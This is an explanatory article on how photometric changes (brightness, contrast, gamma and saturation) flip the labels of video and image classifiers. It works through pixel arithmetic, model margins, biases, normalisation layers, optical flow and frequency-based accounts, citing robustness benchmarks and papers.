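# How Brightness and Contrast Changes Cause Video Recognition Errors

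## What are brightness and contrast changes, and how does a model recognise a video?

Video recognition is the task of labelling a short video, usually with the name of the action in it, such as pouring, cycling or bowling a cricket ball. Neural networks now do this after training on large collections of labelled footage. Their labels can change when only the brightness, contrast or colour of the frames changes. For example, a model might correctly label a clip of a woman cycling along a grey road as "riding a bike". If someone lowers the contrast until the picture looks hazy, the model might label the same clip "skateboarding", even though a person would still see a woman riding a bicycle.

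The claim that a person would still see the same scene also needs evidence, from experiments that test people and models on the same clips. *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than 3,000 people and one video model. The kitchen clips were cropped smaller and smaller or had their frames put out of order, but their lighting was not changed. People's recognition dropped sharply once a crop removed critical details, such as the hand on the object, while the model's declined more gradually.

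### Brightness, contrast, gamma and saturation

A digital frame is a grid of pixels. In ordinary colour video, each pixel holds three whole numbers, for red, green and blue, each ranging from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (as much as the format allows). A photometric change alters these numbers without moving anything in the scene. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests models that answer questions about still images. It includes increases and decreases in brightness, contrast, gamma and saturation.

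A brightness offset, b, adds the same amount to every value in the frame:

x′ = x + b

A contrast factor, c, multiplies each value's distance from the frame's mean. Below 1 it flattens the picture, and above 1 it sharpens the differences:

x′ = mean + c(x − mean)

Gamma bends the scale. It leaves 0 and 255 where they are and moves everything in between, lightening the picture when γ is below 1 (some software uses 1/γ instead, which reverses the direction):

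x′ = 255 × (x/255)^γ

Saturation works within a single pixel. It moves the red, green and blue values towards or away from that pixel's own grey level, which software commonly computes as 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue:

x′ = grey + s(x − grey)

The table shows all four applied to the values 60, 120 and 180. In the first three rows, these are the pixels of a tiny grey frame with a mean of 120. In the last row, they are the red, green and blue values of one bluish pixel, whose grey level is 108.9.

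| Change | Calculation | 60 becomes | 120 becomes | 180 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness offset, b = 40 | x + 40 | 100 | 160 | 220 |
| Contrast factor, c = 0.5 | 120 + 0.5(x − 120) | 90 | 120 | 150 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.5 | 255 × (x/255)^0.5 | 124 | 175 | 214 |
| Saturation factor, s = 0.5 | 108.9 + 0.5(x − 108.9) | 84 | 114 | 144 |

The offset keeps the gaps between neighbouring values at 60, while the contrast factor halves them. Gamma makes the gaps unequal, at 51 and 39, because it spreads out dark values and compresses bright ones.

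Changing a video's brightness can erase detail because pixel values must stay between 0 and 255. Adding 40 to pixels with values of 200, 230 and 250 gives 240, 270 and 290, and software then reduces the last two to 255, which is called clipping. Subtracting 40 afterwards gives 200, 215 and 215, so the 20-level difference between the two brighter pixels is lost, along with any edge or texture it formed. If no values are clipped, subtracting the offset restores the original pixels exactly.

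Rounding causes a similar loss at low contrast. With c = 0.1 and a mean of 120, the values 118, 120 and 122 become 119.8, 120 and 120.2, and a whole-number format stores all three as 120. The full 256 levels shrink to 27. Software that keeps decimals avoids this loss, so two experiments with the same c may give their models different pictures if only one of them rounds.

Definitions also vary between papers. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) adds a single number b for brightness and uses a contrast formula that involves the mean. *VerifIoU* (2024), on object detectors, also adds a constant for brightness, but it defines contrast as multiplying the pixel values by a factor. A factor of 0.5 turns 60, 120 and 180 into 30, 60 and 90, which lowers the contrast and darkens the picture, so either change could cause a loss of accuracy.

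The number given for a brightness change also depends on the scale. *Vid-SME* (2025), which studies whether one can tell which videos a model was trained on, adds or subtracts 20, 60 or 100 levels on a scale from 0 to 255 for its mild, moderate and severe brightness changes. On the scale from 0 to 1 that many video models use internally, 100 levels is about 0.39. If values are capped at 255, adding 100 turns every value of 155 or more into the same white.

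None of these formulas exactly matches what a camera does. Exposure is the amount of light the sensor collects for a frame, and it depends mainly on shutter time and aperture. Doubling the shutter time doubles the light at every point on the sensor rather than adding a fixed amount, and the camera then applies a tone curve before it stores pixel values. Some tests imitate this process more closely than others. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of video question answering under poor visual conditions, produces overexposure by scaling intensities, applying nonlinear tone mapping and clipping. Its synthetic night scenes also include rendered headlights, glare and sensor noise, which a negative brightness offset alone would not produce.

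### From a clip to a label

A model rarely receives the whole video as input. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), an open-source test suite for video classifiers, describes the usual steps. Software decodes the file into an array of pixel values, samples one or more clips from it, resizes and crops the frames, and normalises the values. The model then computes a score, or logit, for every class, and the software combines the clips' scores into one label for the video. Normalising usually means subtracting a fixed number from each colour channel and dividing by another. These numbers are the same for every video, so normalising does not cancel a brightness offset.

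A clip is a short sequence of frames, often sampled sparsely from the video. *Performance Evaluation of Action Recognition Models on Low Quality Videos* (Otani, Hashiguchi and colleagues, 2022) lists the settings for several standard models. TimeSformer takes 8 frames, one from every 32 in the video, which cover about eight seconds at 30 frames per second. SlowFast takes 32 frames, every second one, which cover about two seconds at the same rate. X3D-XS, the smallest model listed, takes 4 frames. With frames cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, a 32-frame clip contains roughly 4.8 million numbers, and a brightness offset shifts all of them by the same amount.

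The model labels a video with the class that has the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose the cycling clip scores 6.1 for "riding a bike" and 5.3 for "skateboarding", a margin of 0.8. If the lower-contrast version scores 4.2 and 4.6, the margin is −0.4 and the model labels the clip "skateboarding". The score for "riding a bike" fell more because the visual features behind the two scores respond differently to the loss of contrast.

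Video models differ in how they turn pixels into scores. The simplest approach is to score each frame separately with an image classifier and average the results. These classifiers are usually convolutional networks, in which small grids of learned weights slide across the picture and respond to patterns such as edges and, in later layers, parts of objects. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020), a survey of more than 200 papers, reports that an early system of this kind, DeepVideo, did equally well on single frames and on stacks of frames. DeepVideo had therefore probably learned little about motion. Two-stream networks dealt with this by adding a second network that works on optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames.

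3D convolutional networks extend the sliding grids through time, so each filter covers a small area over several consecutive frames and can respond directly to movement. I3D, one of the best known, adapts an image network by "inflating" its filters, which means adding a time dimension to them. SlowFast runs two such networks side by side, one at a low frame rate for appearance and one at a high frame rate for motion.

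Video transformers, such as TimeSformer and Video Swin, cut the frames into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. They then use attention, which updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of the lists from other patches, in the same frame and in other frames.

The newest family of models joins a video encoder to a language model. The encoder converts sampled frames into vectors, and the language model takes these vectors and a written question and produces text instead of a score for each of a fixed set of classes. To test these models, He and colleagues ask multiple-choice questions and record the letter of the chosen option. The number of frames sampled varies widely between models. In their tests, the Qwen models aim for two frames per second, up to 768 frames, while VITA-1.5 gets at most 16.

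### Two datasets: Kinetics-400 and Something-Something v2

Much of the evidence on action recognition comes from two video collections. Kinetics-400 has about 240,000 training videos and 20,000 validation videos from YouTube, each trimmed to about ten seconds and grouped into 400 classes of human action. Something-Something v2 has 220,847 videos of two to six seconds, grouped into 174 classes of simple actions with everyday objects, such as opening something or covering something with something else.

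Kinetics-400 and Something-Something v2 test different abilities. Zhu and colleagues point out that a single frame from Kinetics-400 is often enough to identify the action. For example, a bicycle suggests "riding a bike", and a cricket pitch suggests "cricket bowling". In Something-Something v2, the first frame of someone dropping an object may look just like the first frame of someone picking it up, and only the order of events distinguishes the two actions. So a model can do well on Kinetics-400 largely by using appearance, which photometric changes alter. On Something-Something v2 it also has to follow movement, which can still be detected in a low-contrast or dark video if the moving edges remain visible. An accuracy loss on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of the loss on the other.

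### Three tests of robustness

"Robust" can refer to three different measurements, and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

Most published figures are averages under corruption. A corruption is a synthetic degradation that takes no account of the model, usually at five levels of severity. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, define the quantity as a model's expected accuracy over the corruptions it may meet:

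R = E_k [ P( f(k(x)) = y ) ]

Here x is a video, y its correct label, f the model and k a corruption drawn at random from those that occur in the world. Nobody knows how often each corruption occurs, so Yi and colleagues apply 12 types at five severities, which gives 60 damaged versions of every test video, and average the results. The 12 types include changes in contrast, brightness and saturation, as well as fog, rain, noise, compression and transmission errors. Each type has equal weight, regardless of how likely it is to affect a given camera.

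A drop in accuracy can be reported in percentage points or as a share of the original accuracy. On a 200-class subset of Kinetics, contrast corruption reduced the accuracy of the 3D network I3D from 70.5% to 46.3%, a loss of 24.2 percentage points, or about a third of its original accuracy.

Natural variation means the differences in lighting, exposure or weather that recorded footage already contains. *Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (2022) tests 90 artificial perturbations in one group of datasets and real-world shifts in a separate dataset, UCF101-DS. Natural footage is more realistic but harder to interpret, because a night drive differs from a day drive in traffic and roads as well as light, and there is usually no clean copy of the same scene for comparison. In GRAPE-Bench, for instance, the real-world videos have no clean versions, while every synthetic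 video has one with identical questions.

Researchers have not settled whether good results on synthetic damage carry over to real footage. Yi and colleagues cite earlier image studies that support each answer. In GRAPE-Bench, one of two similarly sized models did better than the other in all four simulated driving conditions but worse in all four real ones.

The third measurement is worst-case accuracy. An adversarial perturbation is a change optimised to make a particular model err. In VCR-Bench, attacks with full access to the model can alter each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255, and they search for the most damaging combination over 20 rounds. For any fixed set of permitted changes, worst-case accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy, and it is often far lower. Such an attack can also do at least as much harm as a brightness change with the same limit, because it can change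 every pixel value by the same amount.

A failed attack does not show that a model is safe, since a better search might have succeeded. Verification instead computes a distance within which no permitted change can alter the label. For a clip of a hammer throw, *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) reports a limit of 548.68 after ten iterations, measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and brightened videos. This guarantees, for that clip and model only, that any smaller brightness increase leaves the label unchanged.

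An attack's success rate depends on which videos it is measured over. Plinskiy and colleagues count only the videos that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model classifies 80 of 100 videos correctly and an attack causes it to misclassify 40 of those, the attack success rate is 50%. The fooling ratio is the share of all tested videos that the attack causes the model to misclassify, which here is 40%.

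### Accuracy loss and flipped decisions

A fall in accuracy does not measure how many decisions changed. Suppose a model labels 1,000 clips and gets 700 right. After a contrast change, 90 right labels become wrong, 40 wrong labels become right, and 60 wrong labels change to other wrong labels. Accuracy falls 5 percentage points, from 70% to 65%, but 190 labels change, so the flip rate is 19%.

*TIVS* (2026), a study of how altered visual input affects language models that take images, gives the general relation. For M questions,

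M × (accuracy after − accuracy before) = (wrong to right) − (right to wrong)

When only two answers are possible, the number of flips is the sum of those two counts. With 400 classes, flips also include changes from one wrong label to another. The flip rate is therefore never smaller than the change in accuracy, and accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change.

Saxena and colleagues tested nine models on still images altered by histogram equalisation, which redistributes pixel values across the available range. On MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions with pictures, an average of 2.7% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.6% from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled out, leaving a net loss of 0.1 percentage points. On MMBench, a broader and more visual test, the average shares were 5.1% and 1.6%, a net loss of 3.5 points.

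Part of the difference arises because the models began with 85% to 91% of MMBench answers right, which left few wrong answers to correct, but only 31% to 42% right on MMMU-Pro. They also relied less on the images on MMMU-Pro, where removing them lowered their scores by 7 to 17 points, compared with at least 43 points on MMBench.

Wrong-to-right changes should not be counted as a benefit of the corruption. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that stronger corruption moved some wrong predictions towards the correct answer but did greater damage to predictions that had been right, and it treats the gains as a sign of instability. For someone who runs one camera and acts on each label as it arrives, the flips matter as much as the average. The term "flip rate" needs checking, because Saxena and colleagues use it in some of their results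 for right-to-wrong changes alone, while *TIVS* counts every changed answer. For the 1,000 clips above, the first definition gives 9% and the second 19%.

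## Why can a change of contrast alone flip a decision?

Lowering a frame's contrast weakens the evidence a model gets from edges and textures, but not the constants inside the model or the evidence from the frame's average brightness. If these favour a wrong class, the model outputs that class once the edges and textures are faint enough. This arithmetic holds exactly for a very simple model and partly for deep networks.

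### The margin of a two-class model

Suppose a model chooses between two classes. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias. The total is the margin, so a positive total means the right label:

margin = Σ wᵢxᵢ + β

Here xᵢ is the value of pixel i, wᵢ its weight and β the bias. Each pixel value equals the frame's mean, μ, plus some detail, dᵢ, which may be positive or negative. Writing xᵢ as μ + dᵢ splits the margin into two parts:

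m = μ Σ wᵢ + β

s = Σ wᵢdᵢ

The part m comes from the frame's mean and the bias, and s comes from the detail. A contrast factor c multiplies every dᵢ and leaves μ alone. If no pixel clips, the margin is then

margin at contrast c = m + c·s

If m = −1 and s = 2, the margin at c = 1 is +1 and the label is right. At c = 0.5 the margin is zero, and at c = 0.4 it is −0.2, so the label is wrong. At c = 0.4 the detail still contributes 0.8 towards the correct class, but that is too little to outweigh the −1 from m.

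The three-pixel frame with values 60, 120 and 180 gives exactly these numbers if the weights are −1/60, 0 and 1/60 and the bias is −1. This model divides the step from the first pixel to the last by 60 and subtracts 1, so it detects an edge only when the step is more than 60 levels. The original step of 120 levels is large enough. At c = 0.4 the frame becomes 96, 120 and 144, and its step of 48 is too small. The bias sets this threshold, without which the model would treat every faint, accidental step as an edge.

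The signs of m and s determine which contrast changes do harm:

| m | s | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | −1 + 2c | Right label above c = 0.5, wrong below it |
| 1 | 2 | 1 + 2c | Right label at every contrast |
| 2 | −1 | 2 − c | Right label below c = 2, wrong above it |
| 1 | −2 | 1 − 2c | Wrong label at c = 1, right below c = 0.5 |

In the last row, lowering the contrast corrects a wrong label. The detail favoured the wrong class, and the model is right only because it now receives less of that detail. For another video with the same average brightness, the same m might favour the wrong answer.

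With 400 classes, the correct class has a separate m and s against each of its 399 rivals, and the label changes when the margin against any one of them falls below zero. The contrast at which this happens varies between clips. With m = −1, a clip with s = 2 flips at c = 0.5, while a clip with s = 20 keeps its label until c falls to 0.05. A moderate loss of contrast can therefore leave most labels unchanged but flip those of clips whose detail only weakly supported the correct class.

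### Brightness offsets and the sum of the weights

A brightness offset b adds the same amount to every pixel, so it changes the margin by

b × Σ wᵢ

If the weights sum to zero and no pixel clips, the offset doesn't change the margin. The weights −1/60, 0 and 1/60 sum to zero. Adding 40 to every pixel leaves the step at 120 levels and the margin at +1.

The model ignores uniform changes of brightness, but clipping removes this protection. Adding 140 gives 200, 260 and 320, which the software stores as 200, 255 and 255. The step shrinks to 55 levels and the margin falls to about −0.08, so the label flips.

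A different model can respond to contrast exactly as this one does but respond quite differently to brightness. Let the weights be −1/60, 1/50 and 1/60 and the bias −3.4. For the original frame, m is still −1 and s is still 2, so every contrast factor gives the same margin as before. But the weights now sum to 0.02, so darkening the frame by 60 levels, to 0, 60 and 120, lowers the margin by 1.2, to −0.2, without any clipping. A model's loss under low contrast is therefore weak evidence of its loss under a brightness offset.

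### Why biases matter in a deep network

Deep networks consist of many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function between layers. In convolutional networks this function is often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

If such a network had no biases, halving every input value would halve every weighted sum in the first layer. ReLU would set the same sums to zero as before and pass on the others at half strength. Pooling, which takes the largest or the average of neighbouring values, also preserves the proportions. So do skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. All the class scores would end up half as large and in the same order. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, prove this for any positive factor:

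scores(c·x) = c × scores(x)

As c falls, the margin shrinks but cannot change sign, so the model's label stays the same. Its probabilities move closer together, so its confidence drops.

Biases change the proportions between units' outputs when the input is scaled. Suppose one unit in the first layer has a weighted sum of 3 and a bias of −2, so it outputs 1. Halving the input reduces the sum to 1.5 and the total to −0.5, so ReLU outputs 0. Another unit has a weighted sum of 1 and a bias of +2, so its output falls only from 3 to 2.5. The next layer therefore receives a different pattern, and later layers can magnify the difference.

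Geng and colleagues measured the effect by training pairs of image classifiers, one with biases and one without, and multiplying the test images by smaller and smaller factors. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing in 10 classes, CIFAR-100 has small colour photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Biases | × 1 | × 0.25 | × 0.1 | × 0.01 |
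|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | With | 89.1 | 67.1 | 24.2 | 10.0 |
| | Without | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | With | 67.6 | 19.9 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| | Without | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | With | 75.4 | 66.7 | 47.3 | 0.2 |
| | Without | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |

At a factor of 0.01, the networks with biases score about as well as a model that gives every picture the same label. The CIFAR-100 pair is the cleanest comparison, because Geng and colleagues built both networks without batch normalisation, a layer that also adds constants. The perfect results at tiny factors also depend on software that keeps decimals, because an ordinary whole-number format would store every pixel as 0 at a factor of 0.001.

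Multiplying every value by 0.25 also darkens the picture, unlike a contrast factor around the frame's mean, which gives

x′ = c·x + (1 − c)·μ

Lowering contrast around the mean produces a scaled frame plus a uniform grey. The proof covers only the scaling, so even a network with no biases can change its label. The same is true of the two-class model, because m still contains μ Σ wᵢ when β is zero.

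Input normalisation adds another constant. Suppose the software subtracts 110 from every pixel value and divides by 50. The values 60, 120 and 180 become −1, 0.2 and 1.4. If the pixel values are halved first, they become −1.6, −1 and −0.4, which is not half of the original input. The network's input is scaled exactly only when the contrast changes around the value that the software subtracts, here 110. If the contrast changes around the frame's mean, this happens only for frames with a mean of 110.

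### What a network answers when the detail fades

At c = 0 the frame is a uniform grey and the two-class model's margin is m. Deep networks also have a default prediction. When Geng and colleagues gave standard networks a completely black image, the networks favoured particular classes. The preference was strong in a vision transformer and weaker in EfficientNet, a convolutional network. A network without bias terms would give every class the same score for that image.

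The constants can also dominate the output when the picture still contains plenty of detail. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that, across eight datasets of images and text, networks' outputs usually moved towards one constant answer as inputs became less like the training data. For a classifier, that answer was close to the frequencies of the classes in the training data, which is the best guess a model can make if it ignores its input.

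To find the cause, Kang and colleagues measured the signals inside networks while rotating handwritten digits or adding noise to small photographs. As the change became stronger, the weighted sums in the later layers shrank, so the biases accounted for more of the output. When the researchers calculated what the network would produce if the signal at a late layer were zero, the result closely matched the class frequencies. Their explanation is that each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few patterns, which are abundant in training images and less so in altered ones.

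This resembles m + c·s with a shrinking second term, but the measurements of internal signals did not isolate the effect of contrast. Adversarial inputs were an exception, producing larger signals than the originals. So was impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the picture, in a model that estimates age from faces. That model predicted higher ages for noisier faces, possibly because it treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. It is a plausible conjecture that low contrast shrinks the late signals of a video network in the same way, because it also weakens the detail in the input.

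If the training classes are equally common, the default answer gives them nearly equal probabilities. The margin on a very faint clip would then be close to zero, and slight differences between biases would decide the label. But some networks strongly prefer certain classes on black images, which suggests that their default is less even.

### Normalisation layers

Many networks rescale their internal signals after each layer. Whether this cancels a change of contrast depends on where the mean and spread used for rescaling come from.

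Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each feature, divides by a standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of examples. In normal use they are stored averages from training, so they stay the same whatever the new video looks like. Suppose a feature's stored mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2. A value of 8 becomes 2. If low contrast halves the value to 4, the layer produces 0 instead of the proportional response of 1. With stored statistics, batch normalisation only applies a fixed weight and bias to each feature. One repair researchers have tried is to recompute the statistics on the new footage, so that the weight and bias are no longer fixed.

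Layer normalisation calculates its mean and spread from the current example, across all the units in a layer. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) shows that multiplying a single input by a positive number leaves the normalised values unchanged, because the mean and spread are multiplied by the same number. Batch normalisation gives unchanged values only if the whole dataset is multiplied by the same number and the statistics change with it.

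Layer normalisation does not, in general, cancel a brightness offset. Adding b to every input value changes each unit's output by b times the sum of that unit's weights. This sum differs between units, so subtracting one common mean cannot remove the change from all of them. Changing the contrast around the frame's mean is the same as scaling the pixel values and adding the same constant to every pixel, so it leaves a remainder for the same reason. Transformers also usually add a bias when they turn a patch into a list of numbers, and many add a code for the patch's position before the first normalisation, neither of which shrinks with the contrast.

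Instance normalisation comes closer to cancelling such a change. For each feature channel of an image, it subtracts the mean over all positions and divides by the spread. *Instance Normalization* (2016) introduced it for networks that repaint photographs in the style of a given artwork, where the photograph's contrast should not affect the result, and also called it "contrast normalization". Suppose such a layer directly follows the first convolution, before any ReLU. The offset b adds the same amount at every position of a channel, so subtracting the mean removes it. The factor c multiplies every deviation from the mean, so dividing by the spread removes it. The rest of the network then receives the same input as before, apart from effects at the image border and a small constant that prevents division by zero.

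Instance normalisation also removes information that a model might need. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017) argues that the layer normalises an image's style, not only its contrast, because it acts on learned features. The researchers tested this by training networks on images already converted to a single style. With batch normalisation, these networks learned as fast as networks with instance normalisation did on the original images. The strength of a feature may help a video classifier tell a candle from a floodlight, or mist from smoke, and instance normalisation discards part of that evidence.

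A normalisation layer cannot restore detail lost to clipping or rounding, because once different pixels have the same value, no later calculation can recover how they differed. If some detail survives, normalisation divides by the small spread of the values, which amplifies rounding errors and sensor noise along with the detail.

### Contrast and brightness over time

A video model can also use differences between frames. If the contrast factor and the frame's mean stay constant from frame to frame, these differences shrink by the same factor as the detail within a frame. Suppose a dark sleeve at level 60 moves across a wall at level 180. The pixels it covers change by 120 levels in the original, but by only 30 at c = 0.25. A motion filter with a bias of −40 would output 80 in the original and nothing in the low-contrast version. Lowering contrast therefore weakens the evidence from movement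 too, although a model may detect movement at a lower contrast than it needs to recognise an object.

A constant brightness offset has no effect on the difference between two frames, unless pixels clip. An offset that varies over time does. If bₜ is the offset of frame t, every pixel's difference changes by

bₜ₊₁ − bₜ

When the brightness of a whole frame changes, every pixel changes, including those in a static background. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. Suppose a moving hand changes 2,000 of them by 40 levels each, a total of 80,000 levels. If the whole frame also brightens by 4 levels at the same time, that adds 200,704 levels, about two and a half times as much. A filter can cancel this uniform rise if it compares neighbouring pixels within each frame, but not if it only compares each pixel with itself a moment later.

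The two-class model makes the condition precise. Let Wₜ be the sum of the weights that the model gives to frame t. Offsets that vary over time change the margin by

Σ bₜWₜ

Suppose the weights sum to −0.1 in one frame and +0.1 in the next. An offset of 40 in both frames changes the margin by −4 + 4 = 0, but an offset of 0 in the first frame and 10 in the second raises it by 1. A constant offset cancels because the weights sum to zero over the whole clip, but flicker, where the offset varies between frames, is only guaranteed to cancel if the weights sum to zero within every frame. An attacker who knows each frame's sum can choose the offsets that do the most damage.

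The same choice arises with instance normalisation in video. Calculating the mean separately for each frame can remove a uniform flicker, but it can also remove brightness changes caused by real events, such as someone switching on a lamp. The flicker remains if one mean is used for the whole clip.

Exposure changes make the differences between frames uneven because they multiply the light at every pixel by the same factor. Ignoring the camera's tone curve, a 5% increase raises a pixel at level 200 by 10 levels and a pixel at level 40 by 2, so the brighter part of a static background appears to change five times as much as the darker part.

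Optical flow, the motion estimate that two-stream networks use as a second input, depends directly on stable brightness. Classical methods assume brightness constancy, which means that a point keeps the same pixel value as it moves. For a small movement along a single row of pixels, this gives

velocity = −(change in value over time) ÷ (change in value per pixel along the row)

If values rise by 10 levels per pixel from left to right across a static edge and the whole frame brightens by 5 levels, the formula gives a velocity of −0.5 pixels per frame, so the edge seems to move left, towards its dark side. The edge on the opposite side of a bright object seems to move right, so a motionless white plate appears to grow when the light increases. The error is larger at soft edges. With a rise of only 2 levels per pixel, the false velocity is 2.5 pixels per frame.

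A constant loss of contrast has no such effect in the ideal case, because c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. With noise, the cancellation is no longer exact, and the same error shifts the estimate more when contrast is lower. An error of 1 level shifts the estimate by 0.1 pixels when the edge rises by 10 levels per pixel, but by 0.5 pixels when c = 0.2 reduces the rise to 2 levels per pixel.

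These results for video come from the formulas, not from experiments on action recognition. Practical flow methods often include some protection against changing light, and a classifier may learn to ignore uniform flicker. Only tests on video models can show how often such false motion changes an action label.

### Does low contrast destroy the information?

A model might fail on low-contrast pictures because they have lost the information it needs, or because its weights and biases suit a different contrast. Training a new model at the lower contrast distinguishes between these explanations. If the information is missing, the new model should fail too.

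In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pan and Zufelt (2020) ran this experiment on still images. They halved or doubled the contrast of several datasets and trained a new network on each version. The table shows each network's accuracy, in per cent, on unattacked images with the same contrast as its training images.

| Dataset | Half contrast | Original | Double contrast |
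|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.97 | 98.34 | 98.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.13 | 74.57 | 72.15 |
| ImageNet | 69.54 | 70.12 | 67.98 |

Halving the contrast lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on ImageNet and did not change it on CIFAR-100. Differences this small could come from chance variation in training. Nearly all the information that these networks use therefore survives at half contrast, and a fixed model fails there because the images no longer match its training data. Doubling the contrast lowered accuracy by more than 2 points on both photographic datasets. Clipping is a likely reason, since doubling pushes many pixel values below 0 or above 255, but Pan and Zufelt did not test this.

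They also cite Dodge and colleagues, who blended test pictures with grey and found that accuracy fell only once contrast was greatly reduced. Flip points well below c = 1 would produce this pattern. At the much lower contrast in the harsher benchmarks, rounding may also destroy information that retraining could not recover.

### The frequency account

A second explanation is based on spatial frequencies. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad, gradual variations, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies are fine patterns, such as hair or the weave of a cloth.

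In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) subtracted original pictures from their corrupted versions and examined the frequencies of the differences. For contrast and fog, most of the difference was in low frequencies, while random noise had much more of its energy in high frequencies.

A contrast change acts "mainly on low frequencies" only in the sense that the largest absolute changes are there. By definition, it changes each pixel by (c − 1)(x − μ), a scaled copy of the picture's own detail, and natural pictures have most of their energy in low frequencies. The proportional change is the same at every frequency, so a contrast factor of 0.5 halves the fine detail as well as the broad shapes. A uniform brightness offset has a frequency of zero because it does not vary across the frame.

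Yin and colleagues tested whether contrast changes and fog do more harm to networks that rely on low frequencies. They trained networks with an input filter that removed either the high frequencies (low-pass) or the low frequencies (high-pass), and compared them with an unfiltered network. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the results for each corruption averaged over five severities. CIFAR-10 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-100, in 10 classes.

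| Test images | CIFAR-10: no filter | Low-pass | High-pass | ImageNet: no filter | Low-pass | High-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 90.0 | 92.8 | 69.8 | 62.1 | 69.2 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 42.9 | 48.9 | 38.4 |

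The results for the low-pass networks support the account on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the filter lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on clean pictures and by 13.1 under low contrast, but improved it under noise. The results for the high-pass networks support the account more clearly on ImageNet, where the filter raised accuracy by 4.6 points under low contrast and by 7.4 in fog, despite a small loss on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, the high-pass filter did not help under low contrast or in fog.

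The account also fails another test. Yin and colleagues created random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency, and trained a network on pictures with this noise added. If frequencies alone mattered, this training should have made the network more accurate in fog. Instead, its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. One reason may be that fog weakens the contrast of objects and the noise does not. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily but has more trouble ignoring low ones, because so much of the content of natural pictures is at low frequencies.

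Later work on still images supports this. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) concludes that robustness to fog, haze and contrast is harder to achieve with this approach than robustness to noise. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) used a training penalty to control which frequencies affect a model's answer. Models that responded to a broad range of frequencies did better under weather corruptions, which include fog, and digital corruptions, which include contrast.

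Researchers also disagree about which frequencies matter most to an ordinary classifier. When Yin and colleagues added single waves of fixed strength to pictures, a normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, instead cites earlier research in describing classifiers as more sensitive to small changes in the low frequencies. The size of the added change may explain the conflict. However, both results concern new patterns added to a picture, while a contrast change only weakens or strengthens the patterns already there.

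### The shrinking spread of learned features

A more direct test is to compare the features that a network computes just before its decision. If low contrast leaves the network with less evidence, pictures of different classes should produce more similar features at low contrast.

*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) tested CLIP, a model that converts pictures and written descriptions into lists of numbers and labels each picture with the description whose list is most similar. The tests covered 15 types of corruption, including contrast, brightness and fog, at five severities each. As every type became more severe, the pictures' lists became less spread out, both between classes and within them. Between-class variance is the average squared distance from each class's mean to the overall mean, and within-class variance is the average squared distance from each picture's list to the mean of its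 own class.

Bao and colleagues compared the spread with accuracy on 76 versions of the CIFAR-100 test set, 75 corrupted and one clean. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with between-class variance and 0.86 with within-class variance. These correlations do not show that reduced spread lowers accuracy, because rising severity could reduce both separately. They also describe averages over whole test sets, so they cannot predict which individual decisions will flip.

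They offer a simplified theory of the collapse. CLIP scales every list of numbers to the same length, so anything that the corruption adds must take up room that class information occupied before. Let A be the strength of the class information, B the strength of irrelevant content such as the background, D the strength of a pattern that the corruption adds to every picture alike, N the strength of random noise and σ the severity. For two equally common classes,

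between-class variance = A ÷ (A + B + σ²(D + N))

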